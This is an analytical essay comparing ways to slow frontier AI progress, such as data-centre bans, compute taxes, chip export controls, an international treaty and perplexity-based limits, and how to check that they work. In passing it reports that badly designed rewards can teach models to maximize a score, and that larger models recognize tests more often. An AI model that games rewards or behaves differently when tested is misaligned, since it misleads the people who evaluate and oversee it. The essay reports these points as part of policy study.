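Most supporters of a moratorium want to protect people from higher electricity bills. A new data centre in one town can raise bills for everyone the same utility serves, and a local ban may only move the data centre to the next district. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. It therefore calls for Congress to act instead of individual towns.

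Whether a data centre raises other people's bills depends on how much it adds to the cost of the grid and how much of that cost it pays. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year to supply 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then uses another billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it costs $50 million a year, the average price falls to about 9.5 cents, because the data centre helps pay for existing power lines. If serving it costs $200 million, the average rises to 10.9 cents.

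Electricity costs have clearly risen in some places. Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale prices rose by as much as 267% between 2020 and 2025. That is an extreme case, and wholesale prices are only part of what a household pays.

A ban would prevent some future increases in electricity bills, but so would making data centres pay for the grid they need. Virginia will require new large users to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. Similar rules already apply in states with more than half of planned capacity. Rystad Energy expects them to discourage mainly speculative projects, which few AI companies depend on. Such rules are a better choice than a ban for someone who only wants lower bills, but they would do little to slow AI.

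A moratorium would put construction workers out of work almost immediately. The industry's association told the Los Angeles Times that it would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs, though the association has an obvious interest in a high figure. Finished data centres employ few people. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes the permanent jobs as specialised and finds that the wider benefit depends on local conditions. Electricians could find other building work fairly easily, but a small town that expected tax revenue for its schools would have no easy replacement for it. Nobody seems to have estimated the net loss of jobs.

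### Useful AI loses chips too

The Institute for Progress objects that a ban would slow AI research while also "foreclosing the use of new AI resources to solve other problems." Under Gan's equations, if compute stayed level for a year instead of quadrupling, research would run at half the speed it would otherwise have reached. Customers would also get half the value they otherwise would have, and even less once they missed out on better models.

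A ban on data centres leaves each company to decide how to divide its chips between research and serving customers. A company that needs revenue might take chips from research, which is what people worried about AI would want. But when OpenAI ran short of compute in September, it turned away some new subscribers while its research continued.

So IFP's objection seems right about new services. It applies less to existing ones, because a hospital could keep using the systems it has if it can still afford them. But scarcity would raise the price of compute, and a small clinic would have more trouble paying than a bank would.

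### Taxing compute

A tax on compute slows research in the same way, by leaving companies with less compute, but the government collects some of the money. Suppose AI companies plan to spend $1 trillion on compute and the government adds a 20% tax. If chip prices before tax stay the same, the companies can buy only $833 billion worth, which is 17% less. At a nine-month doubling time, that is a delay of about 72 days. The government receives the other $167 billion, which it could use to cut taxes on wages. If it used a ban to reduce compute by the same amount, much of that money would go to the owners of existing data centres, who could charge higher rents.

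But chip prices might not stay the same. When factories are already making as many advanced chips as they can, sellers charge whatever buyers will pay. Buyers won't pay more in total because of a tax, so sellers would cut their prices. AI companies would then get as many chips as before, and Nvidia's shareholders would pay the tax. In the tight market of 2026, a 20% tax might delay AI by much less than 72 days, and perhaps hardly at all. Over several years, lower profits would lead to fewer chip factories, and more of the tax would fall on AI companies and their customers.

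Even a tax that worked as planned would delay the growth of compute only once, by 72 days. Compute would then go on doubling every nine months. To stretch the doubling time to 18 months, the government would have to raise the price including tax by 59% every year. After three years, compute would cost four times as much as it would without the tax.

A tax on buying chips can't separate training from inference because both use the same chips. A tax on training alone would need a meter that shows what each chip is doing, and it would miss most automated AI research, which runs on inference. It would probably work better to tax all the compute a company uses and refund the tax on whatever it sells to outside customers. Tax authorities already check invoices for value-added tax, which businesses reclaim in a similar way. As with minimum compute shares, auditors would have to check that the customers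 were real and that the output sold to them didn't come back as training data.

More exact taxes depend on technology still at an early stage. IFP wants the US government and industry to build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre, where outsiders could confirm what the chips were doing without learning the company's secrets. Until that technology is ready, the cheapest measure of this kind may be ending the tax breaks that many states give data centres. Thomas finds that 18% of planned data-centre capacity is in states whose winning candidate wants to change such breaks or other rules but hasn't supported a pause.

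Taxing electricity would do little to slow AI. By Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, running a rack of AI chips costs at most about 3% of what it rents for, so even doubling that cost would delay AI by 12 days at most. An aluminium smelter could not survive a doubling of its electricity price, and households would suffer too. Phillips Robins found that energy costs matter much less to a data centre than how soon it gets power. Refusing grid connections to data centres, as Texas is doing, therefore slows AI far more than raising electricity prices does, without affecting other users.

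### Keeping chips from China

Chip export controls are the best-tested restriction on compute. Since 2022, the United States has limited sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, but Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

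The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Licences, smuggled chips or Chinese-made ones could shorten the delay.

Experience so far suggests that a chip shortage slows AI progress less than one might expect. In mid-2025, the United States had about five times as much AI compute as China. If compute doubles every nine months, China was about 21 months behind in compute, yet the AI Futures Project thinks it trails by only four to eight months in AI itself. One reason is that China relies on American methods and models. Another is that American companies use much of their extra compute to serve customers. It is hard to tell how much of the American lead is due to the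 export controls, because American companies were ahead before 2022.

These controls target a rival and do not slow AI worldwide. As long as factories can sell every advanced chip they make, a chip that can't be sold to China will probably be sold to an American company, which may be closer to the frontier. Controls on chipmaking machines are a partial exception, because they reduce the number of chips China can make and so the world's supply.

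IFP supports stricter controls for a different reason. It argues that a larger lead would give the United States more time to manage the dangers of automated research. This is plausible only if American companies use the lead to slow down. If they keep racing each other, the controls would only change which country automates research first.

Sellers can lose a lot of money when rules change suddenly. In spring 2025, the US government began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in the quarter to April, mostly for stock it couldn't sell, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next quarter. Losses from the new rule may be smaller because other customers want the same chips, but data-centre owners in other countries may find it harder to replace their Chinese tenants. No estimate of the rule's total cost seems to be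 public.

### A treaty against large training runs

A restriction on compute slows AI everywhere only if the main countries all take part. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out what that might require in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead their proposed agreement and try to bring in every other country.

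The agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. A well-run H100 can perform about 10^15 useful operations a second, so 16 would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the prohibited level.

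This limit is very strict. At $2.40 an hour, 10^24 operations cost less than $1 million. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many to train. People could keep using such models but couldn't train new ones of that size.

The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise weaken the compute limits every year. It would ban work that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. Many of these people do nothing dangerous today, and the agreement would give states new power to watch them. Its defenders reply that superintelligence in the hands of one company would concentrate power much more than the agreement would.

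Customers would keep existing AI, which data centres could continue to run under inspection. The agreement also allows self-driving cars and other specialised systems. But the training limit could affect science. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train, so its developers would have needed an exception or a smaller model.

### Whether a cheaper agreement could work

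Scher and colleagues consider several less demanding plans and reject them all. Inspecting only new chips would leave existing ones uninspected, and a secret project could use those if there were enough of them, however small their share of the world's supply. Waiting until AI is clearly dangerous would allow chips to spread further. By then, someone might also have trained a dangerous model, and inspectors would have to control its use as well.

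They also doubt that AI systems can solve the safety problem quickly, because weak systems may be unable to do the research and stronger ones may themselves be dangerous. They think better defences wouldn't be enough either, because some attacks are cheap and very hard to stop. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot, but think it might also be too short.

These arguments show that each cheaper plan could fail, but they rule the plans out only for someone who needs near certainty that nobody will build superintelligence for decades. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and think the true risk is higher. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, or who thinks two extra years of safety research would remove most of it, could reasonably prefer minimum compute shares or a refundable tax.

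The agreement may also have become less adequate since November 2025. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. By August 2026, according to IFP, Anthropic's models were clearly better than people at speeding up model training in the same amount of time. If that warning now applies, the agreement would also have to restrict some uses of existing AI, which would harm the economy more.

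Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets and prevent some useful AI from being built, but they don't estimate the size of these losses. The total loss would probably be modest at first, apart from a fall in share prices, because existing models would stay in use. After ten years, it could be very large if better models would otherwise have supplied much of the world's growth.

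### Slowdown gained for output lost

The ranking below is a judgment about how much each measure slows frontier research relative to the output it sacrifices. The cost estimates for the bans assume that building and equipping a gigawatt of data centres costs about $30 billion, roughly what Cleanview's figures imply, and that a third of this is American production. The estimates leave out lost AI services and stock market losses.

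| Rank | Instrument | Delay to frontier research | US output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | International agreement | Years, for as long as it holds | No estimate; probably modest at first, then rising |
| 2 | 20% compute tax with refunds for outside customers | 0 to 72 days | At most 0.1% a year |
| 3 | 20% tax on all compute | 0 to 72 days | At most 0.2% a year |
| 4 | National ban on new sites | About 5 months by the end of 2029 | About 0.6% a year |
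| 5 | Federal bill as written | About 13 months by the end of 2029 | About 1.2% a year, plus idle hardware |
| 6 | Long state pauses | About 16 days, less if projects move | Under 0.1% a year, mostly recovered later |
| 7 | Doubling electricity prices | At most 12 days | No estimate; probably large |
| 8 | Chip export controls on China | Near zero worldwide | No estimate; billions of dollars for sellers |

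For the same loss of output, the federal bill delays AI by about as much as the ban on new sites. The bill ranks lower because it wastes half-finished buildings and is more likely to cause a stock market crash. But a government that wanted a long delay soon might choose it, since a ban on new sites would have little effect before 2028.

The agreement ranks first, but its ranking is the least certain because the agreement depends on the United States and China letting each other's inspectors into their data centres, which neither has offered to do. The taxes need no foreign consent, but they rank high partly because their estimated cost is low, and they may achieve nothing while chips are scarce. A government could test this by introducing a small tax and watching whether AI companies bought fewer chips or Nvidia lowered its prices.

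## Checking whether a targeted slowdown works

A government could introduce a small tax that leads AI companies to buy fewer chips but doesn't slow AI research. The research could move to companies outside the government's reach, or better algorithms could make up for the missing chips. AI progress and economic growth also change speed for many other reasons, so anyone judging a measure has to estimate what would have happened without it.

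### Research that moves to another country or company

*Leakage* means restricted activity moves to a place or company the restriction doesn't cover. Americans worry mostly about leakage to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates, largely from public release dates, that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones. The true lead may be about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

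Chinese companies can train on the output of American models (*distillation*), use methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training material more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the leading American companies have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. Distillation cuts that lead by about half.

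A slower American frontier would therefore slow China too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. As a rough check using the same figures, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month lead. If American companies gave up half their research compute, they would eventually lose about three months of that lead.

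A complete halt is riskier. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, and this help fades as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, the follower would need only 4.4 months. (The 12 months is a judgment by the AI Futures Project that Gan fitted the model to, so it doesn't independently confirm that group's estimate.)

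Some rules could make the world as a whole less safe. Gan finds that if the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling or a lag on the models used for research lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. Both rules slow the leader mostly late in the race, when models are very capable and the follower can catch up.

Leakage can also happen within a country. Felipe Calero notes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a cap on each company's research compute restricts only the largest companies, so smaller ones can catch up.

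The main sign of leakage would be the restricted companies slowing down while the best model available anywhere keeps improving at the old rate. Release dates can falsely suggest leakage. If American companies held each finished model back for six extra months, the published gap with China would at first shrink by up to six months, even if nobody's research had changed speed.

A government should also decide beforehand how much of its lead it is willing to lose. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). If the government hasn't set a limit on how much it will lose, opponents could use any narrowing of the lead as a reason to end the slowdown.

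### Better algorithms in place of compute

A company with less compute can still make progress by using it better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had access to the company's training data, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), far fewer than outsiders had estimated.

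This is a problem for rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute. A threshold of 10^26 operations, or the 10^27 that Calero uses as an example, would have missed most of these models. The limit of 10^24 in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would probably have stopped most of them, but even a limit that low becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives some idea of how quickly training can become more efficient. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to less than two. That is a 33-fold improvement over roughly two years, or almost sixfold a year. If frontier training improved as fast, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 after two years to keep stopping equally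 capable models. At that level, it would start to restrict scientific models too. Large models may improve more slowly, since the contestants are perfecting one small task.

Calero therefore favours limiting the total compute a company uses for research. The final training run uses only about a tenth of this, although that figure comes from one company in one year. Most new algorithms come from the experiments that use the rest. Calero would keep a separate cap on individual training runs, so that a company couldn't use its whole allowance to train one model. Neither cap would stop companies from using ideas published elsewhere.

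A regulator could detect substitution by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed test score. If that amount starts falling faster after a limit on compute, better algorithms are making up for some of the missing chips. The research organisation METR has also used the training contest to find out when AI can improve algorithms more cheaply than people can. Human contestants needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, and the best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. AI was cheaper than people only for budgets up to $3,300, and some models weren't cheaper at any budget. Newer models may do much better, and a rapid rise in the $3,300 threshold would be a sign that a limit on compute will soon slow research less.

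### Research counted as something else

AI companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so a rule about the share of compute each gets depends on how companies label their work. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives three requirements for a definition of capability research. Restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the restriction should still work when companies try to relabel what they do, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet all three requirements, but it would leave no compute for customers or safety.

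Westover and Sheffield's compromise exempts some work and treats doubtful cases as capability research, because they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The drawback for growth is that some useful products would count as research and arrive later. If experts found the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development, which would make the rule simpler but less precise.

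Voluntary promises have the same problem. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for capability research, though it may use it for safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. Anthropic also postponed its next large training run from November to January, but outsiders can't check either date.

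Auditors can compare a company's claims with its customers' records. If a company says it has raised the customers' share of its compute from 45% to 70%, customers should be getting about 56% more compute than they otherwise would have. If their use hasn't risen, the chips may be idle or the company may still be using them for research. Rapid improvement at a company that reports hardly any research would also be suspicious. Calero suggests making a rough estimate of research compute by subtracting customer use from all the compute a company owns.

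### The jump after a pause

Even a pause that everyone obeys may gain little time. Suppose a government bans large training runs for a year but lets companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms. If compute doubles every nine months, companies will have 2.5 times as much when the ban ends. If algorithms have also improved sixfold, they can train as if they had 15 times their old compute. This stored-up progress, called the *overhang*, is roughly what they would have gained over the year anyway, but it could now arrive in one step.

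Calero thinks extra time is most useful in a "critical window", when AI is advanced enough for researchers to study a danger but not yet advanced enough to cause it. A pause that ends before the window opens only delays the window, and AI may then pass through it faster than it would have otherwise. Gan's model of a domestic pause gave the opposite result for safety, because Gan assumed that faster steps aren't more dangerous in total.

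Calero would instead let capability rise slowly, with limits that the government can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. Each company would have a cap on research compute and pay a tax that rises as it nears the cap. A company could earn a higher cap by showing that it can handle faster progress safely. Because AI keeps improving under such limits, less held-back progress builds up than during a complete halt. The government can also slow AI most when preparation is most useful.

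An adjustable limit requires a government that can tell where the dangerous levels are. Calero accepts that a full pause may be better if the danger appears suddenly, without good warning signs, or if people need a very long time to prepare. An adjustable limit also gives companies something to lobby about every year, and it still allows an overhang, which makes cheating more attractive because a cheater can gain more.

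Growing compute also makes an agreement between countries harder to enforce. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries pause AI research, but their compute keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that secretly resumed research would need to catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to notice and respond. Inspectors would have to find cheating faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, the time to catch up falls below 6.89 months after 18.9 months, and the necessary monitoring then costs more than a country gains from the agreement.

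| Change to the agreement | How long both countries have reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both do matched safety research that inspectors can check | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not even at the start |

The AI Futures Project's international proposal, Plan A, includes a five-year pause, much longer than any of these periods. The figures depend on Gan's assumed payoffs, and the monitoring cost leaves out the military secrets a country might reveal to inspectors. But the table suggests that cheaper inspection is worth developing before a pause begins.

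A slowdown could also limit the growth of compute. In the example of the year-long ban, freezing the number of chips would cut the jump from 15-fold to sixfold, and limiting research would cut it further. In Gan's agreement, the time to respond shrinks because compute grows, so a limit on new chips would make it shrink more slowly or stop shrinking. However, Calero considers limits on chip factories and on research outside AI companies very costly.

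Such limits may be less necessary during a long slowdown. If AI companies expect slower progress, they may order fewer chips, which could also slow improvements in chips, because chipmakers learn to make better ones partly by making more. Calero thinks this could shrink the overhang over several years, though not during a six-month pause. But if customers are so short of compute that they still buy every chip, production will keep growing. A regulator should therefore track how much compute companies could switch back to research, and how close smaller developers are to the limit.

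### Whether perplexity can serve as a speed limit

A limit that changes with the evidence needs a measure of how far AI has advanced. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

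log-perplexity = average of −ln *p*

A lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 37% would score 0.99, and one that gave it 47% would score about 0.76. Developers measure the score after *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic calls this score pretraining loss.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to pass a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they had made a specific improvement in monitoring AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI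 Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date.

Perplexity has stayed useful while models outgrew one benchmark after another, and it has also shown a change of pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's score fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

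Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. It ignores the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal reports the comparison Kaplan made, using OpenAI's perplexity figures and Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
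| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three of Anthropic's models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. So low perplexity is good evidence that a model is capable, but it isn't safe to conclude from high perplexity that a model is weak.

Kaplan expects that a limit on perplexity would also lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and to use the delay to find better training methods. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, adds that badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize a score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's tests, its larger pretrained models behaved somewhat better than its smaller ones. Its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5,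 had a misalignment score of 3.19, compared with 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Larger models also recognize tests more often, so the true difference may be smaller.

Companies can't compare their scores directly either, because each tests on its own text and divides it into tokens differently. A regulator could give every company the same secret text, but a company that had trained on more text of that kind would look more advanced than it is.

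Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki lists several of these weaknesses and wants other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan supports sharing the figures but would rather base limits on a finished model's capability, on whether it can evade monitoring, and on how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also wants independent auditors working inside the companies, since some of the most capable models are never released. Perplexity seems more useful as an early warning than as the limit itself, because a company can measure it before a model has learned its most dangerous skills.

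### What to track

The measures that Kaplan prefers have problems too. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, which makes it harder to manipulate than any single test. But benchmarks stop distinguishing between models that solve nearly every task. METR's evaluators have the same difficulty, judging by the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

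The uncertainty in measuring AI progress can be larger than the effect of a slowdown. METR estimates the length of the programming tasks an AI model can just about complete, measured by how long they would take a person. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). IFP reports that this length has been doubling about every seven months. A year after Opus 4.6, it would be about 39 hours at that pace and about 22 hours at half that pace. Both figures are within the range for Opus 4.6, so a regulator would need better tests or results from many models to tell whether the slowdown measure had worked.

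No single figure is enough, but several together would make most failures visible:

| | What to track | What should happen if the measure works | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Capability of the best model anywhere, released or not | Rises more slowly than forecasters expected | Secret models and noisy tests |
| AI | Compute needed for a fixed test score | Falls no faster than before | Training aimed at the test |
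| AI | How much AI speeds up research | Rises slowly or stays level | Companies' own estimates |
| AI | Compute that could return to research | Stays small | Chips held by related companies |
| Growth | Output outside frontier research | Stays close to the forecast | Revisions and unrelated shocks |
| Growth | Customers' use of AI | Grows at least as fast as before | Free trials, or wasteful use |
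| Growth | Price of a given AI task | Keeps falling | Companies selling at a loss |
| Growth | Investment outside AI | Stays level or rises | Changes in interest rates |

Most of the figures on the AI side are available only to the companies. IFP therefore wants companies to publish how far they have automated research, and wants Congress to protect employees who report problems. It also recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would help the government check what companies report. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give at least as much attention to the share of development work that AI does, and to progress in monitoring AI, as to test scores.

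### Showing that growth was unharmed

An economy that keeps growing after a limit on research might have grown faster without it. The best available test is probably to compare industries that rely heavily on the newest AI models with industries that hardly use them. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* shows that such a division is possible. Between April and November 2026, business users' weekly requests to frontier models rose 3.5-fold, while all their requests rose 1.4-fold. Engineering and IT staff used these models more than people in sales or administration. The figures also suggest that firms value better models soon after their release, so a long limit could do real damage.

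For example, productivity might grow by 3% a year in the heavy-use industries and 2% in the others before the limit, and by 2.6% and 2.1% a year after it. The gap would have narrowed from 1 percentage point to 0.5, which suggests that the limit reduced growth in the heavy-use industries by half a point. If those industries produce a fifth of all output, the limit reduced growth in the whole economy by about 0.1 points. Economists would have to choose the two groups before the limit began and check that the gap had been fairly steady until then.

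This comparison misses losses that affect every industry. About 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, and a fall in share prices would reduce spending on restaurant meals as well as software. To detect such losses, economists could compare total output, excluding frontier research, with forecasts made before the limit, adjusted for later changes in oil prices and other shocks. Comparing the US with other countries would help less, because British firms, for example, also use American models and would have to wait for better ones too.

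A government should say in advance how large a loss of growth it would accept, and the whole plausible range of losses should fall below that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.2 percentage points a year and economists estimate a loss of 0.1, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between a gain of 0.3 and a loss of 0.5. That estimate doesn't show that the loss stayed within the limit. GDP figures alone can't provide the necessary precision quickly. BEA first estimated growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 1.4%, and its third estimate was 0.5%.

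Economists could detect some kinds of harm sooner from customers' records. Every few months, they could ask a fixed group of hospitals, insurers and software firms which tasks they give to AI, what they pay, and which other tasks they would give it if models were better or cheaper. If prices stopped falling and the list of those other tasks kept growing, the limit would already be harming these customers, even if GDP still looked normal.

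## Choosing between a targeted and a general slowdown

If targeted measures drive AI research abroad or fail in the legislature, a government could still try to slow AI by slowing the whole economy. Hardly anyone campaigns for this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project and wants the United States and China to pause frontier research together, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." But a government can slow the economy without causing a recession, and people who worry about AI already face choices about some of the milder ways to do it.

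### From withholding help to shrinking output

The mildest form of general slowdown is to stop promoting growth. For example, a donor might decline to fund a campaign for looser housing rules. Nobody loses anything they already have, although some people never get the homes or jobs that the campaign would have brought. Buhler's question was mainly about choices like this.

A government goes further if it withdraws support from activities that produce growth indirectly, such as science, skilled migration and new companies. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates that spending a dollar on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Cutting science funding would probably slow medicine but have little effect on AI because, as Clancy notes, large companies drive AI progress, while universities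 still make most of the fundamental advances in biology.

Clancy finds that pausing science would be worthwhile under some conditions, but the danger in that model is engineered viruses. The case for a pause depends heavily on whose forecasts one believes. Clancy estimates that specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the risk implied by the forecasts of generalists with good track records.

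Cutting migration in general isn't much better targeted at AI. The IMF calls stricter US immigration policy a "negative supply shock" but describes a strong boom in AI investment over the same period. Refusing visas only to AI researchers would do more to slow AI, as would ending public support for AI start-ups while keeping it for bakeries and machine shops. A government that can take these targeted measures doesn't need to cut migration or business support in general.

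The harshest form of general slowdown is to shrink output on purpose, for instance by raising taxes and interest rates until people spend less. The Covid-19 pandemic is a partial precedent. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But closing a restaurant directly prevented infections, while it would do almost nothing to stop a company from training a model.

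### A year's delay through GDP alone

Suppose again that AI companies' inputs move one for one with GDP and that compute doubles every six months, which means it quadruples in a year. To be a year behind schedule, AI companies must have a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have had. If the only way to bring that about is to make the whole economy smaller, output has to be 75% lower:

fall in output = 1 − 2^(−12 ÷ 6) = 75%

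The result depends on how fast compute grows. On Epoch AI's figures, the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, so the necessary fall is 80%. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so the necessary fall is 60%. The table applies the same formula to some actual slumps. The two smallest falls come from S&P Global (2025).

| Fall in output | Comparable event in the United States | Delay if compute doubles every 6 months | Delay if it doubles every 9 months |
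|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | After the dot-com bust of 2000 | 1 day | 1 day |
| 4% | After the 2008 financial crisis | 11 days | 16 days |
| 25% | Roughly the Great Depression | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 60% | None | 8 months | 12 months |
| 75% | None | 12 months | 18 months |

Output would also have to stay that low until AI reached the level people fear, because companies could buy the chips they had put off buying as soon as the economy recovered. If the fall were spread over ten years, an economy that would have grown 2% a year would have to shrink 11% a year instead.

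A targeted measure delays AI research as much as a general slowdown at about a hundredth of the cost. AI investment is almost 1% of world output, so directly removing three-quarters of it would initially reduce output by at most about 0.75%, not counting lost AI services and stock market losses.

The assumption that compute falls one-for-one with GDP could be wrong in either direction. A cash-rich AI company's compute would probably fall by less than GDP, because a slump makes engineers and electricity easier to get. The formula also assumes that a slump delays better algorithms as well as chips. If researchers kept improving algorithms at the old pace, even a 75% fall in output would delay AI by less than a year. The whole world's economy would also have to shrink, since otherwise research could continue in the countries that kept growing.

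### When a slump ends an investment boom

A recession could slow AI much more if it scared investors away from the field. Benjamin Todd argues that progress in AI has depended on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. A burst bubble would end the growth in investment and probably the growth in people joining. Todd therefore expects it to slow AI much more than the dot-com bust slowed the technology behind the internet.

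The effect could be large. AI investment has been growing by about 70% a year, and the computing power of the chips sold by 150%. If investment stayed level while chips kept improving, computing power sold would grow by 47% a year. After two years, it would reach the level the old trend would have reached in ten months, a delay of 14 months.

Such a crash has become easier to imagine because AI companies now need outside money. According to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026), capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will reach 113% of their operating cash flow this year, up from 69% in 2025. Oracle is spending more than twice its cash flow, while Alphabet and Microsoft are still spending slightly less than theirs. A loss of confidence might therefore stop Oracle's building programme but leave Google's research largely intact.

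Economists disagree about how much damage a crash would do elsewhere in the economy. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) simulated the boom using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, assuming that 75% of the extra data-centre investment went on imports. It found that the investment had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% when combined with the gains in share prices. If both the investment and the share-price gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which the paper describes as "nothing resembling a recession".

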